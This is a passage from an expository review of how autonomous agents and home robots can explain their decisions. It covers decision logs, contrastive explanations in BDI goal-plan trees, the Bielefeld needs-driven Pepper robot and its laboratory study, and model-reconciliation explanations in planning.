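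ICEE also needs a record of where each procedure came from, because the assistant learned some procedures and people wrote others. When McGuinness and colleagues interviewed ten users, many said they couldn't tell whether to trust a result without knowing its sources. For the person whose jigsaw the robot put away, the source may be the most useful part of the answer. If the robot answers, "A developer wrote a rule that things on the floor are out of place," the person can tell that somebody needs to change the rule and that they don't need to reword their own instruction.

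### What should go into the record

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) turned these scattered efforts into a specification. They define *explainable agency* as an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them, and divide it into four abilities. Judging by the papers that describe them, none of the three early systems had all four.

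| Ability | Debrief | Full Spectrum Command | ICEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain choices made while planning, including rejected options | No, the pilot chose its actions step by step | No, the soldiers followed stored tasks | Partly, the design gives access to alternatives at past decisions |
| Report actions at different levels of detail | Yes | Partly, for platoons only | Yes |
| Explain how events departed from the plan and how the agent adapted | Partly, it could name an action the pilot might have taken instead | No, it reported only the current state | No, explaining failures was future work |
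| Use concepts that people know | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Langley and colleagues say that both the fighter pilot and the Army soldiers answer counterfactual questions. This seems to be wrong about the soldiers, since van Lent and colleagues write that their system performs no "what if" simulations.

According to Langley and colleagues, an agent needs three components to have all four abilities. The first is a way to represent its options, choices and criteria, using both symbols and numbers. The second is an *episodic memory* that stores what it considered while planning, what it did, and what made it change its plan. The third is a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that memory and reply in familiar terms. Debrief's episodic memory held situations and actions but not the options and values behind each choice. Debrief worked out the reasons later by rerunning the agent, which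 is reliable only if the agent still decides the same way.

For the evening when the home robot asked to be plugged in, the trace should include the two drive strengths, the three goals with their relevance numbers and strengths, the temperature, the random draw, and the rule or network output that then sent the robot to the armchair. This is a few dozen numbers, which are easy to store.

Developers also need to agree on what the entries mean, especially if different programs write and read them. *Ontologies*, which are formal vocabularies of things and the relations between them, can help. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, designed one around 18 questions that people should be able to answer from a record of an agent's mental states, such as which beliefs motivated a desire, what triggered a piece of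 reasoning, and which mental states were valid at a particular time. The ontology has 22 classes and 71 relations. Developers can use it to record when each belief, desire and intention arose, when it was valid, and its justification.

The period of validity matters for explaining the robot's third evening. From the first day, the robot believed that the charger was in the hall, and it stopped believing this only when it reached the hall and saw no charger. If the record contained only the latest map, with the charger behind the sofa, the trip to the hall would look pointless.

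Zuppiroli and colleagues also tested whether their ontology helps GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to notice contradictions in tasks with places and times. They ran each test with and without the ontology in the prompt. The ontology helped in two of nine tests and made no difference in the others. One of the extra contradictions, buying water filters while at work, may not be a real contradiction, since people can shop online at work. So far, the case for the ontology rests on how well it organises a record.

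### Goals, beliefs and preferences in a tree

A good record contains far more detail than anyone wants in an explanation. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* describes the usual approach for BDI agents, in which an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the log when someone requests an explanation. Michael Winikoff and several co-authors have developed the most detailed algorithm of this kind. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues illustrate it in *Why Bad Coffee?* with an agent that needs coffee at a university.

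The algorithm uses a goal-plan tree. At the ends of the branches are actions, each with *preconditions*, which must hold before the action, and *postconditions*, which hold after it. All the other nodes are goals. To achieve some goals the agent must do everything below them, and to achieve others it chooses one option. Each option can have a condition that determines when it is available. The coffee tree looks like this:

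- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office
    - Go to the office, get a coffee pod, get the coffee
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money
    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

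The kitchen coffee is free but bad, Ann's is good, and the shop's is very good but expensive.

An explanation is a set of *factors* of three kinds, which come from Bertram Malle's research on the reasons people give for their own behaviour. A *desire* is a goal the agent was pursuing. A *belief* is a condition the agent thought was true or false. A *valuing* is a preference for one option over another.

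Suppose Ann is out, the agent has its own card and some money, and it could also borrow a colleague's card. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Somebody then asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree.

1. It collects the goals above the action, but skips those for which the agent only had to choose an option, because the chosen option is more informative. "Get a staff card" and "get coffee" therefore drop out, which leaves the desire for kitchen coffee.
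2. It collects the conditions that made the action possible. The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available.
3. It looks for options that were unavailable. Ann was not in her office.
4. It looks for options that were available but that the agent didn't take. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

This gives six factors: one desire, three beliefs and two valuings. If the question is about a later action, step 2 also collects the preconditions of the actions before it, except those that an earlier action brought about. For example, it includes having money as a precondition of paying at the shop, but omits being at the shop because the previous action took the agent there.

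Winikoff and colleagues also include two kinds of factor that the newer paper, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, leaves out. One is a preparatory reason, such as paying in order to get the coffee, and the other is a failed attempt. If the agent walks to Ann's office, finds that she has just left and goes to the shop, it can answer that it had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had already tried to get coffee from Ann. The home robot would need to cite a failed attempt to explain why it was looking behind the sofa. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree, so a robot could easily use it during a conversation.

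### What "instead of" removes

Six factors make a long answer to a question about a card. If the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the algorithm uses the second half of the question to determine what to leave out.

The algorithm finds the lowest goal that the two actions share, which is "get a staff card". It keeps the choice made there and drops the goals, conditions and choices higher up. The desire for kitchen coffee, the preference for it over shop coffee and Ann's absence would all have been the same with a colleague's card, so none of them explains the difference. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The algorithm also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about one of those actions instead if it had been surprising.

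How much this filter removes depends heavily on the foil. Suppose the person asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop. The lowest shared goal is now "get coffee", at the top of the tree. Under the definitions in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, the filter keeps all six factors, including the preference for the agent's own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop. A better filter would also remove choices the agent made further down its own branch.

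People often leave the foil unstated. The algorithm then considers every *valid foil*, meaning any action that the agent could have taken instead as the first step after a different choice. It drops a factor only if that factor is irrelevant to every valid foil. When the agent gets its own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. All six factors are relevant to going to the shop, so the filter removes none of them here unless the person states the foil.

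The definition also has a gap when an action has no valid foil. Going to the kitchen has none, because it is the second step of a fixed sequence and no choice leads directly to it. If the question doesn't state a foil, the formula combines the answers for all valid foils, so here it returns an empty answer. A working system could give the full explanation instead.

### How much shorter do the answers get?

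*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* measures how much shorter contrastive answers are than full answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and a maximum depth of five, with two to five children per goal, roughly matching a tree that other researchers had written by hand. For every action in every tree, a program compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil. When the full answer had more than ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length as the full answer grew longer. Contrastive answers were also much shorter on two existing trees, one for lift control and one for logistics.

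One reason is that full answers accumulate the preconditions of earlier actions, while contrastive answers leave them out. The result is good evidence that contrastive answers stay manageable in larger trees, at least when the person names a foil. The program always had a foil, so the test doesn't measure the reduction in factors for a plain "why?". The test also counted factors without checking whether they were the ones a person needed. A separate study with people had more mixed results.

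An agent can give short answers without any of this. Maaike Harbers had already developed explanations for BDI agents using fixed patterns. One pattern gives the goal and the belief that made the action possible, as in "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room." A fixed pattern is easy to program and always brief, but it gives the same answer whatever the person had expected, so somebody who thought the agent would go to the shop doesn't learn why it didn't. When Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of the coffee agent's behaviour, the participants ranked this pattern below an explanation with both beliefs and valuings. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, by Winikoff and Sidorenko, also found evidence that the single-factor explanations in some earlier work were too short.

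### Finding the moment when the alternative became impossible

If a robot answers "There was no beer in the fridge", somebody who put beer there that morning may want to know when the robot looked. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* answers contrastive questions by finding the event in the log that ruled out the foil.

In their example, a household robot goes to fetch a beer, finds the fridge empty and orders more online. Its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan first identifies the plan that produced the order. Next it looks for plans that include getting a beer from the fridge, and if there are several it picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan. It then finds the conditions that only the foil plan requires:

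$$\Delta = \text{Pre}(\text{foil plan}) \setminus \text{Pre}(\text{actual plan})$$

Here $\text{Pre}$ is the set of a plan's conditions, including the event that triggers it. In the example, $\Delta$ contains only "beer is available in the fridge". Finally, Ex-Plan searches backwards through the log for the last event that made this condition false. In this case, that event is the robot's discovery that the fridge was empty. The owner can compare that moment with their own memory of the day.

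The method needs a log of every change in beliefs and goals, every plan selection, every action, and the plans themselves. It also assumes that the plans stay the same after the agent starts up, which excludes a robot that learns new ones. And it can explain only why the foil was impossible. If there was beer in the fridge and the robot simply preferred to order more, the log contains no event that ruled out the fridge. The home robot's choice between asking for help and driving to an accessible charger is also a preference between possible options, so Ex-Plan's search would find nothing to report. Davies and Esfandiari evaluated the method on three scenarios, which shows that it runs but not how often real questions are of the kind it can answer.

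### When a component bypasses the log

All these methods work only if the log contains the cause. The architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues propose for hazardous environments therefore routes all information through a *central executive*, which consists of the BDI agent and an explainer that answers questions about the agent's decisions. The explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from the data, the plan it chose, and why it chose that plan. Components may also communicate directly, to avoid a bottleneck, as long as the central executive receives the same information at the same time.

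Suppose the home robot has a stair alarm that stops its wheels without informing the central executive. While driving to its charger, the robot halts at the top of the stairs. Its log contains a goal of recharging, a plan to cross the landing, and then no movement. If the person asks why it stopped, the best answer it can give is that it doesn't know. A worse explainer might give a plausible but false reason based on whatever belief changed at about that time, such as that the person had come out of the bedroom.

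Full Spectrum Command had such a gap. A fast module handled immediate reactions such as taking cover, while a slower one divided the platoon's tasks among its soldiers. The log recorded shots, units and tasks, but van Lent and colleagues list no entry for taking cover, so the log would not have recorded why a soldier ran behind a wall.

Sending the explainer a copy of the stair alarm's signal would solve the robot's problem. But Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented their design, so it is unclear how much a real robot would slow down if every component had to report everything.

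### What the algorithm takes for granted

Even with a complete log, Winikoff's algorithm needs a goal-plan tree that matches how the agent works. For a BDI agent, developers can derive the tree from the plans the agent runs, so it is likely to match. For other agents, someone may have to write the tree separately, and it can then go out of date like the hand-written explanations of simulated soldiers.

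Even a correct tree can give an incomplete answer. Asked about the jigsaw, the robot could reply, "I wanted to tidy the living room, and the jigsaw was out of place." Both factors are true and contributed to the decision, but the person wants to know why the robot believed the jigsaw was out of place, and the algorithm explains only actions. Debrief could have explained part of the belief by deleting facts until the belief disappeared, which would have shown that it depended on the jigsaw being on the floor. It might have missed the other half of the rule, that the jigsaw isn't furniture, because that condition is the absence of a fact.

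The algorithm also needs a record of which conditions held when the agent made its choice. Ann's absence helps to explain the kitchen coffee only if the agent knew about it. An agent that takes the first suitable option may never check the others. An explainer that later looks up Ann's calendar and reports that she was out would then be citing a fact that played no part in the decision. The log should therefore distinguish conditions the agent found to be false from those it never checked.

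Valuings are the weakest part of the explanation for a robot with needs. In its basic form, the algorithm infers them from the agent's choice. For example, if the agent took its own card when a colleague's was available, it must have preferred its own. This answer to "why?" is almost circular. Winikoff and colleagues improve on it by labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance, so the agent can answer that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. The home robot could similarly report how much each drive added to the strength of each goal.

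Chance causes a more serious error. The robot sometimes picks "recharge", the weakest of its three goals. The basic algorithm would find two available options that the robot didn't take and wrongly report that it preferred recharging to both. To explain such a choice correctly, the robot has to use the recorded goal strengths and the random draw, and trace the goal back to a need, as an explanation engine from Bielefeld University does for a social robot.

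## How can a robot driven by needs explain itself in conversation?

The Bielefeld robot is the closest real counterpart to the home robot because it has needs, chooses its behaviour based on them, and answers questions about that behaviour aloud. It came out of VIVA, a German project to develop a lively companion robot for the home. In *Towards Self-Explaining Social Robots*, Stange, Buschmeier and colleagues (2019) argued that people easily understand a robot that responds to a command but will often be puzzled by one that starts things by itself. Their design had two needs, relaxation and social contact. In *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022) implemented a larger version on the humanoid robot Pepper and tried it out with people.

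### From a need to a movement

The 2022 robot has five needs: energy, social contact, certainty, relaxation and entertainment. It also models two of the user's needs, contact and rest. A component called the Needs Engine stores each need as a number from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a less satisfied need. Each number rises steadily at its own rate, and events can also change it. Because the numbers for the user's needs also rise automatically over time, they are largely assumptions.

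Suppose the robot is standing idle when somebody walks in.

1. **Perception.** The robot registers a person. Its interaction mode changes from "alone" to "co-presence", and its need for social contact goes up.
2. **Choice of strategy.** The Decision Engine considers the *strategies* that are possible in this mode. A strategy is a high-level behaviour with preconditions, an average duration and a list of its expected effects on the needs. There are six: idling, initiating contact, greeting, getting acquainted, loosening up and charging. The engine selects "initiate contact".
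3. **Snapshot.** The engine saves a *decision snapshot*, which contains the chosen strategy and the level of every need when the decision began.
4. **Behaviour tree.** Each strategy runs as a *behaviour tree*, a branching structure of conditions and actions. This one first checks whether the robot is already near the person. If it isn't, the tree starts the action "approach user". Once the robot is close enough, the tree moves on to establishing eye contact.
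5. **Movement.** A controller passes each action to the software that drives the wheels, moves the arms or produces speech.
6. **Update.** When the strategy succeeds, the engine adjusts the needs it was meant to satisfy.

Two of the difficulties with explaining CLARION don't arise here, because the engine takes the best-scoring plan without a random draw and no neural network chooses the strategy. The snapshot also keeps the old need levels, so the robot can explain a past decision from the needs it had at the time.

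### The charger or the armchair?

The Decision Engine lists every plan that would fit into a set period, where a plan is a sequence of one or more strategies. For each plan $P$ it predicts how strong each need $i$ will be at the end:

$$\text{expected need}_i = \text{current need}_i + \sum_{S \in P} \left(\text{impact}_{S,i} + t_S \times \text{growth}_i\right)$$

Here $t_S$ is the average duration of strategy $S$, and the impact is negative if the strategy helps to satisfy the need. The engine then adds up the squares of the expected needs, each multiplied by a weight:

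$$\text{score}(P) = \sum_i w_i \times (\text{expected need}_i)^2$$

The plan with the lowest score wins, and the robot starts its first strategy.

Suppose the home robot uses this formula with two needs, each with a weight of 1. Its need for energy is 0.6 and its need for contact is 0.7. Charging would lower the need for energy by 0.5, and approaching the user would lower the need for contact by 0.5. Both needs grow by 0.05 during either action.

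| Strategy | Energy afterwards | Contact afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.585 |
| Approach the user | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.485 |

The robot approaches the user. Without the squares, both strategies would score 0.90. Squaring makes one badly unmet need count for more than two moderate ones, and with these numbers the robot serves whichever need is greater. If energy had twice the weight of contact, charging would score about 0.61 and approaching about 0.91, so the robot would charge instead. Stange, Hassan and colleagues used the same weights for every user.

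Planning ahead is useful because one strategy can make another possible. For example, the robot has to greet someone before it can get acquainted with them. But the formula adds up a plan's effects regardless of their order. If the home robot has time for both strategies, "charge, then approach" and "approach, then charge" each score 0.13. The published formula doesn't break the tie, so the robot's choice may depend on a detail such as the order in which the program lists its plans.

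The robot must wait 30 seconds before repeating a strategy, which keeps it from getting stuck in one behaviour. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* lists no strategy that satisfies the need for entertainment, so this need keeps rising. Its only effect is to favour shorter plans slightly, because it grows less while they run.

### From reasons to sentences

The robot's explanations draw on Bertram Malle's research, as do the factors in the coffee agent's explanations. According to Malle's *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005), people call an action intentional if the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to perform the action, had the skill to do so, and was aware of fulfilling the intention while acting. Malle also distinguishes desires from intentions. People can desire anything, including other people's actions, but they can intend only their own actions. An intention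 usually results from reasoning and, as in a BDI agent, carries a commitment.

The robot's needs serve as its desires, and the strategy it selects serves as its intention. Its closest equivalent to a belief is a numerical prediction of how much approaching the user will reduce its need for contact. Stange, Hassan and colleagues derive five types of explanation from these parts. Three types each give a single item (a need, an intention or an action), and the other two link an action to an intention or an intention to a need.

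Which type the user hears depends on the question:

| The user asks | The robot gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Action | "I am driving to the charging station." |
| For more, after "what" | Action and intention | "I am approaching you, because I wanted to establish contact with you." |
| Why are you doing that? | Intention | "I wanted to establish contact with you." |
| For more, after "why" | Intention and need | "I wanted to establish contact with you, because my need for social contact was high." |

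A user who began with "what" can ask for more a second time to get the answer in the last row. A need never appears by itself in the dialogue. To fill in the last template, the robot takes the strategy from the decision snapshot and names the need that this strategy affects most. It then uses thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 to describe the level of that need as "existent", "medium" or "high".

People don't always count a need as a reason. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son for breaking a window. "My son broke the window" is her reason, because she could have had that thought while deciding. "She is a tyrant" may also explain the punishment, but she would hardly have thought "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." Knobe and Malle say her character belongs to the *causal history* of her reason, as emotions and bodily states can. By this test, the robot's need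 for contact is more like a reason, since the Decision Engine uses the level of that need in its calculation. The arrival of a person, which raised the need, belongs to the causal history.

Somebody who has just walked in might find "because you came in" the more useful answer. The 2019 design included explanations that cite an event, such as "Because I saw you sitting there", and others that cite a belief, such as one about charging from sunlight. The version tested in 2022 had neither. Its developers list events that change needs as a later addition, after they test such explanations with people.

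There is some evidence that people expect robots to explain their actions in terms of mental states. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a machine with a single gripper arm to one that closely resembles a woman. Each person wrote down how they would expect the robot to explain ten household actions. Most of the 1,800 explanations referred to mental capacities, even for the least human-like robot, and the share was higher for the more human-like ones. They mainly mentioned what the robot perceived ("The fridge was empty"), wanted or knew. Few mentioned feelings, so people would probably be surprised by "I was lonely", which Stange, Buschmeier and colleagues suggested as a needs-based answer. The study only measured which explanations people expect,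 and these aren't necessarily helpful.

### Five requirements

Stange, Hassan and colleagues argue that developers have to design the explanations together with the behaviour. They set five requirements for the architecture:

1. Developers can inspect every component that plays a causal part in the robot's reasoning and planning.
2. The messages between components have clear meanings that relate to the social situation.
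3. The robot uses types of explanation that researchers have tested with people, and its way of explaining is itself open to explanation.
4. The robot collects the information for an explanation while it acts, and updates it whenever something changes.
5. The robot recognises spoken requests and adapts its answers to them, even in the middle of another conversation.

The third requirement is based on the group's own studies with videos of robots. The fourth allows the robot to answer immediately. Whenever the robot starts a new strategy or action, the Explanation Engine updates a small record of the current action, the current strategy, the robot's needs at the time of the decision and the strategy's expected effects on those needs. This record covers only the present, which turned out to be a serious limitation.

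### Eleven conversations in a laboratory

Twelve people each spent time alone with the robot in a laboratory furnished as a living room. A system failure ended one session, and the other 11 lasted just over seven minutes on average. The participants were 23 to 34 years old, and eight had never interacted with a social robot. The experimenters asked them to find out what the robot was doing and why, and told them they could ask it.

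The robot chose its own behaviour, with some help from the experimenters. It couldn't yet detect that somebody was in the room, so they sent it that information. They also raised its need for energy by hand, because its simulated energy level wasn't connected to the real battery.

| Type of request | Answered correctly | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| What | 7 | 7 |
| Why | 8 | 3 |
| More detail | 1 | 3 |
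| Total | 16 | 13 |

Nine of the 16 correct answers came when the robot lacked a current action or a current strategy, so it replied that it was doing nothing or was not pursuing any goal. These answers matched its records but were unhelpful. Only seven of the 29 requests, about a quarter, got a correct answer about something the robot was doing.

Many of the unhelpful answers came when participants asked why the robot had driven away from them, which was among the things they most wanted to know. The dialogue software had sent the command to drive away straight to the controller, so neither the Decision Engine nor the explanation record contained it. If the robot was still moving when somebody asked, "I am doing nothing" was false as well as unhelpful. The driving away is a clear counterexample to Stange, Hassan and colleagues' conclusion that the robot's answers indirectly confirm the first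 requirement, that every causally relevant component is open to inspection.

The participants rated the explanations on scales from 1 to 7. They found them understandable (5.27), but gave them only 4.09 for justifying the behaviour and 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, for helping to understand why it happened. This is plausible for a robot that often says it is doing nothing, since that statement is easy to understand but explains little. Participants rated the robot itself 5.24 for likeability, 4.89 for intelligence and 4.58 for trustworthiness.

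No control group met the same robot without explanations, so nobody can tell whether the explanations raised or lowered any of these ratings. With only 11 people, a few unusual sessions could also have shifted the averages considerably. The published effect sizes make the results look much stronger than they are. The paper reports an effect size of 4.43 for how understandable the explanations were, which would be enormous. That figure appears to be the mean divided by the standard deviation, which compares the rating with zero, even though zero was not a possible score. Measured from the midpoint of the scale, the effect size is about 1.07.

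The study also provides almost no evidence about explanations that mention needs. The robot names a need only when asked for more detail, and it answered only one such request, so at most one participant heard the kind of explanation the architecture was built to give. The evaluation does show that a robot can choose its behaviour based on needs and keep an explanation ready during a conversation.

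### Questions about the past, and questions nobody asks

A question such as "Why did you drive away?" usually refers to something that has already happened. In *Resolving References in Natural Language Explanation Requests about Robot Behavior in HRI*, Schröder, Stange and Kopp (2023) therefore gave the robot an episodic memory stored as a graph. The robot looks for clues in the question, such as the verb "drive" or the word "earlier", then searches its memory for matching episodes and scores them to find the one the user means. It can also use this memory to explain strategies that failed.

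*Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot* (2025) deals with longer periods by storing only selected events, mostly the conditions that start or stop a behaviour. In its example, a robot carrying medicine loses sight of the therapist it is following, so it stops following and asks the therapist to come back. Its log links the change of behaviour to the therapist's disappearance, so the robot can explain it later, with a language model polishing the wording. Designers choose in advance which events to record, so the log would have helped explain why the Bielefeld robot drove away only if its designers had thought to include that event. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reviews a more ambitious use of such memories, in which robots keep their causal explanations and later use them to improve their own behaviour.

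A better memory helps the robot explain itself only if somebody asks. The 11 participants made fewer than three requests each, although their task was to find out the robot's reasons. Stange and Kopp describe them as hesitant in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (2023). People at home, with no experimenter to encourage them, might ask even less.

The kitchen robot that Wang and colleagues designed explains its next action without being asked if the user wouldn't expect that action at that point. It gives the explanation before acting and adds the action to the expected ones, so it explains each surprising sequence only once. Explaining in advance may not be the best timing for undesirable behaviour, though. In the video studies for *Tell Me Why (and What)!*, Stange's 2022 dissertation, it worked less well than explaining such behaviour afterwards.

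### Was the need for contact really the reason?

Suppose the home robot explains why it chose the armchair over the charger by telling the person, "I wanted to establish contact with you, because my need for social contact was high." That need was 0.7, the threshold for "high". With the need lowered to 0.5, the same calculation makes the robot charge instead. The need was therefore a cause of the decision, and the explanation is faithful, though incomplete.

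This explanation leaves out the comparison between the two needs, however. If the need for energy had been 0.8, the robot would have driven to the charger even if its need for contact had been the same. "My need for contact was higher than my need for energy" would distinguish the two cases and is hardly any longer. The decision snapshot already contains both numbers.

The template can also name the wrong need, because it selects the one that the strategy affects most, however weak that need was. In the Bielefeld architecture, initiating contact serves the robot's need for social contact and the user's need for contact. Suppose it lowers the robot's need by 0.4 and the user's by 0.3, while loosening up lowers the robot's need for relaxation by 0.4. The robot's need for contact is 0.4, its need for relaxation is 0.6, and the user's need for contact is 0.9. With equal weights, no growth and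 no need falling below zero, the scores are:

| | Initiate contact | Loosen up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needs as described | 0.72 | 1.01 | Initiate contact |
| Robot's need for contact set to zero | 0.72 | 0.85 | Initiate contact |
| User's need for contact set to zero | 0.36 | 0.20 | Loosen up |

The robot comes over because the user seems to need company, but it says it came "because my need for social contact was medium". That need made no difference to the choice, but the user would conclude that the robot had come for its own sake. A better rule would set each need to zero in turn, repeat the calculation, and name a need whose removal changes the choice. With seven needs and six strategies, this would take very little computing, but the robot would also have to store the weights, growth rates and durations it used, because the average durations change as it gains experience.

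The template omits other causes. The robot may have picked a strategy because its favourite was blocked for 30 seconds, or because the strategy could lead to a better one. The cause may also be a failure of perception. In the laboratory, if the robot couldn't find the participant's face, it stayed in co-presence mode, where it couldn't start getting acquainted, and stretched instead. Seven of the 11 participants mentioned its stretching or its moving away without notice as irritating. If one of them had asked why it was stretching and then asked for more detail, the template would have produced an answer about its need for relaxation. "I couldn't see your face" would have been closer to the truth, and the participant could have done something about it.

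## How can an explanation fit what the person already believes?

An answer can name the right need and still leave the person puzzled. In an example from the 2019 design by Stange and colleagues, a person's new robot sets off for the balcony because it has detected sunshine and can charge its battery from sunlight. If the person asks why it is going there, the robot could truthfully answer "I want to recharge". But the person doesn't know about the solar charging, so this answer would confuse them more.

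The answer leaves out a belief about the world. Stange and colleagues suggest two answers that would work better. The robot could say that it is looking for sunlight because it can charge from solar energy, or that it is driving to the balcony because it can get sunlight only outside. The second answer would suit someone who knows that the robot charges from solar energy but thinks it could get enough sunlight by the window. Their architecture stores a model of the user, but they don't specify how the robot would use it to find the missing belief.

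### The smallest change that makes a plan look best

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to fit an explanation to what the person already believes. The robot plans with a model of the current state of the world, its goals, and its actions with their conditions, effects and costs. The person has their own version of that model, which may be wrong or out of date, so the robot's lowest-cost plan may look wasteful or impossible to them. In *model reconciliation*, the robot explains its plan by changing the person's model, and every change must agree with the robot's own model.

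Let $\pi$ be the robot's plan, $\widehat{M}$ the person's model after the changes, and $C$ the cost of a plan in a model. The explanation is *complete* if no plan is cheaper than the robot's in the updated model:

$$C(\pi, \widehat{M}) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi', \widehat{M})$$

A *minimally complete* explanation achieves this with the fewest changes.

Suppose the home robot has solar charging too, and the person already knows that it needs to recharge. A shorter drive makes a better plan. The balcony is 4 minutes away. The charger is normally 3 minutes away, but a detour around a chair makes it 6. The person doesn't know about the solar charging or the chair, or that the kitchen door is shut.

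| What the robot tells the person | Charger, in the person's model | Balcony, in the person's model | Plan that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 minutes | No charging there | Charger |
| Sunlight charges the battery | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Charger |
| A chair is in the way of the charger | 6 minutes | No charging there | Charger |
| Both facts | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | Balcony |

The minimally complete explanation consists of both facts. A list of every difference between the models would also be complete, but it would include the kitchen door, which affects neither trip.

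The fact about sunlight is enough to make the trip understandable, though the person may still wonder why the robot didn't use the nearer charger. This answer would still count as an explanation under the looser definition in *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), which only requires an explanation to shrink the gap in cost between the robot's plan and the one the person expected. If the person put the chair there themselves, the fact about sunlight is already a complete explanation for them.

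There can be several minimal explanations. If a thick rug also slowed the robot down enough to rule out the charger, the robot could mention either the rug or the chair. The search doesn't rank one above the other, but the person might prefer to hear about the chair because it is easier to move. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value theoretically equivalent changes differently.

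A minimally complete explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. Tucking in the arm lowers the torso automatically. Someone who knows only that Fetch must tuck in its arm will accept a plan to tuck and then move, but if they later learn that it must lower its torso too, they will think the plan is missing a step. A *monotonic* explanation prevents this by including the link between arm and torso from the start. It is usually longer, but it stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

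How much shorter a minimal explanation is depends on the task. In tests with simulated planetary rovers, one or two changes out of ten were enough, but in delivery problems the robot needed four or five out of five. The search can be very slow, because $n$ differences allow $2^n$ versions of the person's model. On block-stacking problems it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues tried replacing the test for optimality with faster checks. On two of the delivery problems this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but the program then gave three changes where a complete explanation needs at least five.

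Batteries make the problem harder in principle. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a battery charging. Optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and the paper questions whether explanations need optimal plans. A home robot comparing three or four trips can check them all, so this limit matters more for long plans.

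### Doing what the person expects

The robot could avoid the explanation by driving to the charger, as the person expects. This is called *explicable* planning, in which the robot picks a plan as close as possible to the best one in the person's model. Here that plan takes two extra minutes, and it wouldn't work if somebody had unplugged the charger.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical paper with the same main title, compared plans for a mock rescue mission by their cost and the explanation they needed. A robot has to cross a damaged building while its commander looks at a map from before the disaster. The robot's best plan had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an explanation with 2.5 changes. A compromise plan had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change. The plan the commander would expect needed no explanation but had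 a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best plan.

If explaining each change adds $\alpha$ to the cost, then on these averages the robot's best plan is preferable when $\alpha$ is below 2, the compromise between 2 and 7.5, and the expected plan above 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different numbers of cases. $\alpha$ may be high for a commander in the middle of a rescue, and is probably low for someone on a couch, at least the first time.

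### Do people explain and judge plans this way?

The 2018 paper also reports two studies with people. In one, participants played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's faulty map to show that their route was correct and the best available. Most of the 12 people given only this instruction marked every difference. Another ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Participants generally agreed that map corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Many added notes of their own, some of which compared the route's cost with that of alternatives.

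In the other study, 27 participants played the commander and had to decide whether a route they were shown was the best one or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The great majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. Participants asked less often when the route was already the best on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time.

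This is good evidence that people can use such explanations to check whether a plan is optimal. It can't show that they would normally care, because the game rewarded them for checking. The person on the couch may be happy with a trip that takes two minutes longer than necessary, as long as it makes sense. Chakraborti and colleagues say people asked about expected routes partly because the scoring rewarded caution and partly because people are not optimal planners.

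In reply to this objection, the 2017 paper suggests allowing plans that are nearly optimal, or comparing the robot's plan with the few that the person is most likely to think of. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that preferences can count as part of the model. If the person cares more about noise than about minutes, that is one more difference to reconcile. The definition then still holds, but the robot has even more to find out about the person.

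In the 2021 work, the person instead adds a constraint by asking a contrastive question. If they ask why the robot isn't using the charger, the planner makes a plan that does use it and compares the two plans' times, 6 minutes against 4. The robot doesn't have to guess what the person believes, but the person has to think of the question. Someone who has never heard of solar charging may need to be told about it first.

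### Guessing what the person believes

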